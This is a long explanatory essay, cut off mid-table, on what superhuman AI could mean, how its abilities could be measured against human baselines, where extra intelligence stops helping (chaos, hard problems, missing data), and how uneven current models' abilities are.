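# What superhuman AI could look like in practice: its likely abilities, its gaps, and how far they can be predicted

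## What would make an AI superhuman, and how would anyone tell?

An AI is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than people. Chess programs have been superhuman for roughly twenty years. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, does this better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else. It is much less clear how well a general-purpose system that surpassed people would persuade, design machines, judge policies, run a firm or write a novel, and what it would still do badly. Some researchers expect such a system to be better than people at everything. Others expect it always to remain worse at some things, or doubt that extra ability would make much difference in human affairs. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the word "superhuman" to mean different things.

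The systems in dispute are mostly AI models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text, images and code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. An agent is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. Its harness is the software around it (tools, memory, standing instructions), and the same model can do far more in a good harness than in a bad one. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

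Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Superintelligence is a higher standard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that is superhuman only at chess therefore doesn't qualify.

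### Breadth and depth

The word "superhuman" conflates how good a system is with how many things it is good at. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates the two in a grid called Levels of AGI. Its dimensions are depth, which is how well a system performs at one ability, and breadth, which is the range of abilities in which it performs well.

| Level | Depth required | Narrow systems | General systems, as of 2023 |
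|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | none (this cell is superintelligence) |

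The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches over *most* cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some of them. The right-hand column is now out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and Rader, 2026) lists the expert baselines that frontier models crossed between 2023 and 2026, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and structured medical diagnosis. According to the paper, people keep a decisive lead in long-horizon reliability and in solving problems that are really new.

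The grid provides terms for describing AI systems more than a way to test them. Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks belong in the general column or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess it is very high, but not all of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels is also underspecified. The grid has only two columns for breadth, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades it in five steps, by how many kinds of task a system masters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that the grid makes generality a yes-or-no property.

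Two dimensions still describe ability better than one. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum essay, criticizes the familiar graph that places a mouse, a chimp, a person and an AI on a single line. In its example, a model that can write code and speak dozens of languages produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. Commenters replied that a newer model managed the task, and that a single line will work well enough if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years. The second reply depends on a prediction, and the essay's argument is stronger for the systems that exist now.

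### Better than whom?

Judging the depth of an AI's ability requires a human comparison, such as a typical adult, a working expert, the best individual alive, a team or a whole firm, or a person with good tools. The choice of comparison alone can determine whether the AI counts as superhuman.

CheXNet, a 2017 model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, beat three of the four radiologists its developers compared it with. It is far better than a typical adult, who can't read an X-ray, so it is superhuman by that standard. It is also superhuman compared with a middling radiologist, if those four were representative, but not compared with the best of the four. The comparison doesn't show whether it would beat a panel of radiologists who confer, or one radiologist who can see CheXNet's output. The grid of Morris and colleagues counts only skilled people, and beating three experts in four makes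 CheXNet a Competent narrow system, three levels below superhuman.

The most demanding human baseline is a large team. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Under its definition, a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and would keep raising the baseline. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one.

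Tools also complicate more ordinary comparisons. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. For deciding whether to allow it on the road, the useful comparison is a human driver with modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving.

Whether an AI counts as superhuman can also depend on cost. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid crowd worker scores about 64%. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at around $3,000 a puzzle, which is about 600 times the $5 or so it costs to have a person do one. That objection soon weakened, as ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task. Human scores need careful interpretation too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without training can solve every task in the second edition of the puzzles,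 but this is true of people as a group, and any one person may miss many of them.

Researchers have often been careless when comparing AI with people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviewed claims that models had overtaken people at understanding language and concluded that the evidence didn't support them, partly because the comparisons favoured the machines. It added that the same evidence couldn't show that people were still ahead. Clearer reporting of how human performance was measured would help. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark quality, asks developers to explain how they measured it and whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and how much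 time they had.

### A profile instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties instead of seeking a single verdict. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The framework treats the other two, problem solving and social cognition, as composites because each draws on several of these building blocks.

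Testing then has three stages. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The researchers keep the test items private so that no model can have seen the answers in training. Second, a large sample of people attempts the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. Third, the researchers calculate the percentage of people the system beat in each faculty. The result is a capability profile, which might place the system at the 95th percentile in memory and the 30th in planning.

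The human sample is a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is close to the typical-adult baseline except for the schooling requirement. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample but might still be worse than a good barrister at cross-examination. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to beat the sample's best performer but chose percentiles because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

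The framework is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests that do exist are public, so models may have trained on them. The accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), adds executive functions to the list of gaps and offers $200,000 in prizes for new tests. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the winners, describes small strategy games in which the goal changes halfway through. In one run Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, wrote that starting to build a farm had been a critical mistake, and then kept building it. Five human testers found the harder set of games trivial, but that is a tiny sample, and zxsimon sees no reason to assume that success at such games carries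 over to real work.

Other groups have already profiled the abilities of AI models and found patterns unlike those of humans. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) gave models a standard adult IQ test. They scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st in perceptual reasoning. On *AwarenessBench* (2026), average scores varied across cognitive functions by about 9 points for human groups and about 45 for models. Frontier models were at or near human level on many functions but behind on metacognition and self-awareness. Researchers call this departure from the human pattern jaggedness.

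Social cognition, which matters a great deal for work with people, is harder to assess. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates it among the strongest abilities of current systems and action planning among the weakest. Given what DeepMind's researchers say about the state of the tests, the high rating for social cognition is somewhat doubtful. A rival scheme, *A Definition of AGI*, takes a "well-educated adult" as its baseline and combines ten components into one percentage, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Whether a single number is a fair summary depends on whether the abilities rise together, as they would if they shared a general factor.

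All these profiles share a limitation that appeared in the IQ study. Once a model reaches the top of a test normed on people, the test can't measure any further improvement, because a percentile is the share of people the model outscores and can't rise once the model outscores everyone.

### Chess has a ruler

Chess players solved this problem by accident. The Elo system gives each player a rating and turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score per game, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

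E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

The best human rating is around 2837, and the best engines are around 3700. That 863-point difference gives the engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−863/400)), or roughly 0.99 per game. Over a hundred games, the human could hope for a draw, possibly two. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has an estimated rating of about 2850, which gives it an expected score of 0.52 against a player rated 2837. By that estimate, Deep Blue was only slightly stronger than the best human, while the best engines are far stronger. Even so, the best human is further ahead of an average serious player, rated about 1500, than the best engines are ahead of the best human.

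Engines get their Elo ratings mostly by playing each other, so their ratings are only roughly comparable with human ones. Elo also measures the odds of winning, which isn't quite the same as skill. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that engines dominate people largely because a high-level game is decided by somebody making a clear mistake, and engines don't make them. Engines mostly draw against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers start them from lopsided positions to find out which is stronger. The essay argues that the measurement problem is much worse outside contests. A benchmark can usually put two systems in the right order, but it can't measure the gap between them, just as scoring 6 out of 10 rather than 4 doesn't make a pupil 50% better at maths.

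Radiology has no Elo rating because radiologists don't play each other. Each reads a scan, and someone compares the reading with a reference answer, which usually comes from other radiologists. As with CheXNet, "superhuman" could mean better than most radiologists or better than the best one. In either case, nobody can say how much better, because the scale stops at full agreement with the reference answer.

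### When the graders fall behind

Manheim generalises this argument in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, using the example of a hypothetical test for chess programs, set up in 1970, in which grandmasters grade the moves. The test works well for decades, but it begins to fail in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters prefer are no longer always the ones that win. Ten years later, their grades are meaningless. Human graders can rank systems up to about their own level, but beyond that, better and worse answers may both look wrong to them.

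Manheim's medical cases show how this could happen unnoticed. Suppose a model flags a cancer that no radiologist can see. The flag contradicts the reference answer, so it counts as an error and lowers the model's score. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, someone still has to go back and check to discover that the model was right. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If a model recommends a drug that doctors consider unsafe for the patient, they'll refuse to give it, and nobody will find out whether the model was right.

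The argument has limits. People can often recognise an answer that they couldn't have produced, and Manheim grants this for mathematical proofs, the standard example. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* offers a statistical reply. It treats human labels as fallible and compares both people and models with an unobserved correct answer. Under its assumptions, a number of language models were superhuman with high probability. The result is meaningful, though it is in tension with the sceptical review of the same field described above. It also covers tasks where each item has one right label, so it offers little help in judging how well an AI handles a merger or a peace treaty.

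The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues rely on, defines intelligence without reference to humans. It is an agent's average performance over every computable task, with simpler tasks given more weight. The score gives a clear meaning to the idea of intelligence beyond ours, but nobody can calculate it, so it can't show whether an actual system is superhuman. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) concluded that no current evaluation method is entirely satisfactory once a system outperforms humanity's collective efforts at a task.

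The remaining option is to find evidence that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. This can come from direct competition, as in chess, from output that can be checked, such as a proof or a program, or from results in the world, such as accident counts for self-driving cars. Even accident counts are limited, because, as Manheim notes, the cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they would still be safer than people at far higher speeds.

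The five kinds of work differ a lot in which of these checks they offer, and designing technology offers the best ones. Code passes its tests or fails, and a chip has a measurable speed. Engineers can check even a design they would never have thought of, though this is slow and expensive when someone has to build it first.

One way to test how well an AI can run an organisation is to measure how much money it makes. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn that into $1,000,000 within several months. A grader can check the bank balance without understanding the AI's strategy. But one firm's results depend a good deal on luck, so a fair test needs many firms or many runs. Profit also leaves out most of what people want from a hospital or a ministry.

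Researchers can test some social skills through contests. A human and a machine can each try to persuade comparable strangers to donate, or bargain for the same goods, and experimenters can compare the donations and deals. The results apply only to the task measured. A system might be superhuman at persuading strangers to make small donations but useless at persuading anyone to give up a drinking habit. For tact, comforting people or sensing a group's mood, researchers mostly rely on human raters.

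Evaluating creative work depends even more on raters. Burnell and colleagues left creativity out of their ten faculties, partly because judging the quality of a novel output is so subjective. Blind tests of audience preference are easy to run, however. If a song exists to please listeners, their preference is the measure of its success, so they can't misjudge it. Critics who think art can be ahead of its audience will disagree. Inventions and mathematical ideas are easier to evaluate, because people can check whether they work.

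Superhuman ability is hardest to verify in policy judgment. Forecasts are the exception, since a forecaster who gives probabilities for dated events gets a score that anyone can compare with a machine's. Policy advice is harder to score because a government adopts a reform once, the effects take years and mix with those of other events, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice. Even with perfect data, voters would disagree about which effects counted as success.

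## What advantages could a machine have, and where would extra ability stop helping?

How far a machine could outdo people at a task depends on what advantages it has over them and how much room the task leaves for improvement. For example, even a superhuman machine couldn't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because the game always ends in a draw when both sides play sensibly.

### Faster, more numerous or smarter

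*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) starts from Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates quality with animals, which don't reach human abilities even with intensive training because they lack some capacity that humans have.

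Speed is the easiest of these to picture. A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. The world would also seem very slow to it, with a six-month drug trial seeming to last 5,000 years.

These forms of superintelligence overlap. *Superintelligence 5*, a commentary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that collective intelligence is mostly a means to greater speed or quality. Even quality might reduce to speed in principle, because a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand. But that person needn't understand the result, and nobody has unlimited time, so distinguishing quality from speed is still useful in practice.

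Digital minds have several routes to all three forms. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the ten advantages that Bostrom listed in 2014, including these:

| Advantage | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | neurons fire at up to about 200 times a second | processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | at most 120 metres a second | up to the speed of light |
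| Number of components | just under 100 billion neurons, in a skull of fixed size | as many as fit in a warehouse, or several |
| Working memory | four or five items at once | probably far larger |
| Copying | each child starts from nothing | exact copies, as fast as hardware allows |
| Shared learning | years of teaching | copies could swap what they have learned as data |
| Editing | experiments on living brains are difficult | developers can change a setting and test the result |
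| Common purpose | members of a group want different things | copies could all have the same goal |

Bostrom adds that processors, unlike brains, don't tire after a few hours. He also expects machines to benefit from specialised modules. People see without effort because part of the brain is dedicated to vision, but they have no such part for programming or business strategy and must work through those problems slowly. A machine with a module for engineering might find a good bridge design as easily as people recognise a face.

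Some of these advantages would be smaller in practice than they look. A processor's clock is ten million times faster than a neuron, but the brain makes up much of the difference by running billions of neurons at once. Machines can swap memories only if they store them in the same format, so Bostrom expects this between copies of one program but not between any two machines.

Copying has a statistical limit too. Suppose n copies of a model each estimate some quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

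σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the copies' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and averaging the answers of a million copies cuts the variance of the error a millionfold. If ρ is 0.5, averaging can't cut the variance by more than half, however many copies there are. Copies with the same training will tend to have the same blind spots, so a million of them are much less useful for pooling judgments than a million different people of equal ability. They are still very useful when the work divides into separate pieces.

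### How much better could an expert be?

Sotala tries to estimate how far a machine could surpass human experts by asking what their expertise consists of and whether a machine could have more of it. In the research he reviews, experts rely on recognising patterns, and when a situation matches none they know, they simulate it in their heads.

His example of pattern recognition is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water did little, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and then the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He had compared the scene with the many kitchen fires he remembered, and it didn't match them.

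The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to hold only about three causal factors and six steps. For example, one professor predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would change after socialism, using inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His main mistake was believing the government's promise to close unproductive plants quickly. A machine could add the government's caution as a fourth factor, along with thousands of others, and correct the whole model whenever a prediction failed.

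It isn't obvious that considering more factors would improve forecasts, so Sotala looks at the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its scoring rule, the Brier score, runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.5. In the first year the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the rest. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on it, so they probably weren't considering far more factors than everyone else. Sotala concludes that a modest increase in how much a forecaster can keep in mind may improve accuracy a lot.

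That is plausible, though superforecasters may also have been more careful or more willing to change their minds. The accuracy of a bigger model, such as a simulation with a thousand variables, also depends on how well it captures the relationships between those variables, and there are few historical cases from which to learn them.

Pattern recognition depends on feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges had real expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts mostly didn't. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out. Some fields may also have no stable patterns to learn, so practice wouldn't help even with good feedback.

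But a field can seem to have no patterns only because people haven't found them. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork before modern meteorology. Sotala thinks individual behaviour may be similar, since simple programs can already use people's Facebook "likes" to describe their personalities slightly better than their friends can. Matching a personality questionnaire is much easier than predicting what somebody will do next, so I would put less weight on this example than he does if the programs weren't so old.

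Extra ability also continues to help at the top of the human range. Sotala's earlier preprint cites a study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. About 1% of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability, 7.5% of the highest quarter, and 19% of a group selected at one in 10,000. People are partly competing with each other for patents, so these figures may overstate how much extra ability adds to the total output of science. But they are evidence against the idea that extra ability stops helping at around the level of a clever graduate.

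Sotala's other argument is that human intelligence is limited by biology, including the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits ran out right at the human level.

### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He expects developers to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks such systems may arrive within one to two years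 but could be considerably further off.

In Bostrom's terms, Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" gets most of its strength from speed and numbers and only a little from quality. He doesn't think it would be all-powerful. His 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Likewise, the marginal return to intelligence, which is what a little more of it adds when everything else stays fixed, can be close to zero. Other things may run short, such as data, time for experiments and people's permission. Some problems are also too complex for anyone to solve, and no amount of intelligence can change physical laws.

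A standard formula from computing shows how much this matters. If a share w of a project consists of unavoidable waiting, and thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If researchers spend six years of a ten-year project waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only about 1.7 times faster. Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold gain. That is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the present total time, so AI would also have to shorten the waiting, by designing better experiments or running many at once. Amodei expects this because he thinks intelligence gradually makes it possible to work around other limits.

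One objection is that nothing in this picture explains why AI would stop a little above the best humans. Amodei thinks much smarter systems will probably follow but will make less difference than people imagine. He told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some of these things than 100 million geniuses. Whether he is right depends largely on how much room for improvement each task has.

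### Too easy or too hard

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that headroom can be small either because a task is very easy or because it is very hard. For example, people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence would call a fair coin toss correctly only 50% of the time, just as people do.

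Most tasks lie between these extremes, and how far a machine could surpass people varies widely. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* gives multiplication as an extreme case, since a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess engines easily beat the world champion, but they can't do a lifetime of his work in a second. The essay attributes the difference to the fact that chess depends partly on judging complicated patterns, which human brains do fairly well, while long multiplication requires only fast and exact steps.

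Machines might have the least room to outperform people in the most open-ended work. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* raises this possibility because the number of options in a complex problem may grow so fast that extra intelligence barely helps, but concludes that it is too soon to tell. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* is more doubtful that people are near any limit, since evolution never selected anyone for running a research programme. That is a good argument about science and engineering, where the best possible performance doesn't depend on human biology. It is much weaker where the world itself is unpredictable, because people and machines then face the same limit.

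### The price of a longer forecast

Chaos provides the clearest example of such a ceiling. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error δ, then after time t the error is about

δ × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, such as the difference between a storm hitting a city and missing it. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for time gives the prediction horizon:

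T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The measurement error δ appears only inside a logarithm. Instruments a thousand times more accurate make δ a thousand times smaller, which raises the logarithm by ln 1000, or about 6.9. The horizon therefore grows by about 6.9/λ, whatever it was before. Another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days. That would be a large improvement. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about 10 days present simulations do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place.

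Real weather would yield less than 20 days, because small errors grow faster than big ones. An error about a single thundercloud can double within hours and then spread to larger patterns. In a simplified example, errors in continent-sized patterns take eight days to ruin a forecast, errors at the next scale down take four days to reach that size, those below take two, and so on. Each finer level of measurement then adds half as much time as the last, and the total never reaches 16 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere has a limit of this kind. Forecasting models also contain errors that perfect measurements wouldn't remove.

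Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable. Weather records can be used to describe a typical June in London, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a particular day next June. Heninger and Johnson grant that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, but add that in some systems even the statistics drift unpredictably. Researchers are uncertain how far any of this applies to human affairs. Single neurons sometimes behave chaotically, but it isn't known whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences into different decisions. If it does, it would be harder for a machine to control a person precisely over a long period.

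### Hard sums, slow answers and other people

Some problems are fully predictable but too big to solve by checking every option. A van that must visit 20 towns and return home has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. A computer that checks a billion routes a second needs nearly two years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about two more towns in the same time.

Clever methods do far better than this, and software has found the best route through thousands of towns. But for the hardest problems, the time needed by every known exact method grows explosively with size. Most computer scientists think no fast exact method exists, though nobody has proved it. In practice, a route 2% longer than the best one is usually fine. Computational hardness prevents machines from finding perfect answers much more often than it prevents them from outperforming people.

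Missing data is a stricter limit. Suppose a drug raises the survival rate from 50% to 51%. A simple trial needs roughly 20,000 patients in each group before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Even a brilliant statistician can't avoid that requirement using only the survival figures. A biologist might avoid it by finding a blood test that reveals the effect sooner, but researchers would still have to collect blood samples from patients.

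Time is often the bottleneck in more ordinary work. Second Thoughts observes that a customer support agent can talk only as fast as the customer, and a crane operator can lift only as fast as the crane. It also supposes that a million copies of Einstein on one project would spend much of their time on routine tasks or waiting for experimental results.

A machine's plans can also fail because other people refuse to cooperate. A patient has to agree to an operation, a regulator has to license the drug, and a rival government has to sign the treaty. Better arguments help when the other side has misunderstood its own interests, but they help less when it understands them and the deal is bad for it.

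### Are people already near the ceiling?

The best-known argument that extra ability would soon stop helping in human affairs is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being anything like a new species. They use the comparison to describe present AI, forecast its future and recommend how to treat it.

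Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns the speed of change. They separate the invention of a method, its development into products and its adoption by users. They expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do, much as factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Slow adoption limits the effect AI has by a given date but not how good it can get, so a reader could accept all of this and still expect systems that are superhuman at nearly everything.

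Two of their predictions do concern ability. They say AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error in these tasks can't be eliminated, so trained people are already close to the best anyone can do. Prospect reports that they also expect AI to stay bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions.

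The forecasting claim sets a demanding human baseline, which includes teams with simple software, so it is harder to refute with the evidence from superforecasters. Superforecasters could see roughly three times as far ahead as other participants without vastly better data, so ordinary forecasters can't have been near the limit of possible accuracy. Lone forecasters weren't at that limit either, since teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 on the Brier score in the first year. Whether a good team is at the limit remains open, though it may well be for long-range questions, since Sotala notes that expert accuracy on political events falls towards chance at three to five years.

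The persuasion claim rests on people's ability to become suspicious, ask a friend or walk away when they stand to lose. A more eloquent persuader doesn't take those options from them. But the limit should vary with the person being persuaded, and it should be lower for a stranger on the street than for a system somebody has confided in for a year. The claim also covers only persuasion against a person's interests, so it is no reason to doubt that a machine could be superhuman at selling people things they are glad to have bought.

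Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI could usefully count as more intelligent than people working with the help of AI. This is hard to dispute as a definition, because the human baseline rises with every new model, but as a forecast it assumes that people will keep adding something. A strong chess player with an engine used to beat an engine alone, but by most accounts the player now adds little or nothing. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also uses the history of chess to suggest how the argument may hold up over time, and considers Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion already false or soon to be.

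*AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives quickly, and *AI as normal technology* disagree less about the near term than their titles suggest. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), both sides agree that AI is mostly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that high benchmark scores don't mean a system can do the corresponding job. They still disagree about the long run.

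### Working around a ceiling

A limit on prediction restricts what a system can achieve only if the system has to predict, and often it can make corrections as it goes instead. Nobody can say which way a broom balanced on a fingertip would be leaning in ten seconds if left alone, but many people can keep it upright with small corrections. If errors double every two days and somebody corrects them every day, they grow by only 41% between corrections. Speed is especially useful here because a faster mind can correct more often.

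Sotala's preprint illustrates this with games. Expert players can't work out a winning strategy from the first move, but they beat novices because they respond better to whatever happens. He grants that no AI could write a plan for every contingency, but argues that it wouldn't need one. Adjusting a plan as events unfold does require current information and enough power to change the outcome, though, and a forecaster who sees a hurricane changing course has no way to redirect it.

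A system can also reach a goal by an easier route. For example, a city that can't predict next year's floods can build drains that cope with any likely flood. Sotala suggests that an AI could concentrate on the fields it can master fastest, such as mathematics and software security, where it can learn mostly from existing material with few new experiments. This works when there is more than one way to reach the goal. A finance minister who asks how a tax cut will affect wages in ten years needs a forecast, and skill in mathematics won't make the economy more predictable.

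A small edge can still be worth a lot. Luck decides most single hands of poker, but over a year the more skilled players end up with the money. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets has about a 73% chance of being ahead after 1,000 of them and about a 98% chance after 10,000. Edges also multiply when one step feeds into the next. Second Thoughts describes a weak programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. By the same logic, a system that is 10% better at each of 20 successive stages ends up nearly seven times better overall.

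Both calculations hold only when the bets are numerous and fairly independent and the opponents don't adapt, and much important work doesn't meet those conditions. An online shop can test thousands of prices in a week and profit from a tiny advantage in each. But a president deciding whether to go to war may face the choice only once, and for a single decision, a 51% chance of being right is barely better than a coin toss.

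## Why would a superhuman AI be better at some things than others?

Some tasks leave more room than others to improve on human performance, so even a perfect machine's lead over people would be uneven. That doesn't explain why present AI models are so uneven, because they often fail at some tasks that nearly everyone can do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's AI institute, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored well enough for a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Yet the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

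### From chess to consultants

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, observed in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, explains it by evolution. Natural selection made people good at moving around because their survival depended on it, which was never true of chess. Walking therefore feels easy and chess feels hard, although writing a program that beats the world chess champion is no longer particularly difficult.

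Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to language models, though. People learn to talk without much effort, yet models handle language very well. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used an AI model. The consultants who used it did much better than the others on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because people can't tell which side a task falls on from how hard it seems.

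What AI can and can't do also changes over time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating, with each new model, any test that has shown agents can't do something.

### Putting a number on it

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. (Morris also led the work on the Levels of AGI grid.) No single person is equally good at everything, so they compare a model with the average of a group of people. For each task they calculate a z-score:

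z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means that the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. One enormous score could swamp all the others, so the method clips every z-score at a limit C, for example 3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

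J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J is 0 for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at every task. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at +C and half at −C. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models, using a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles:

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
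|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
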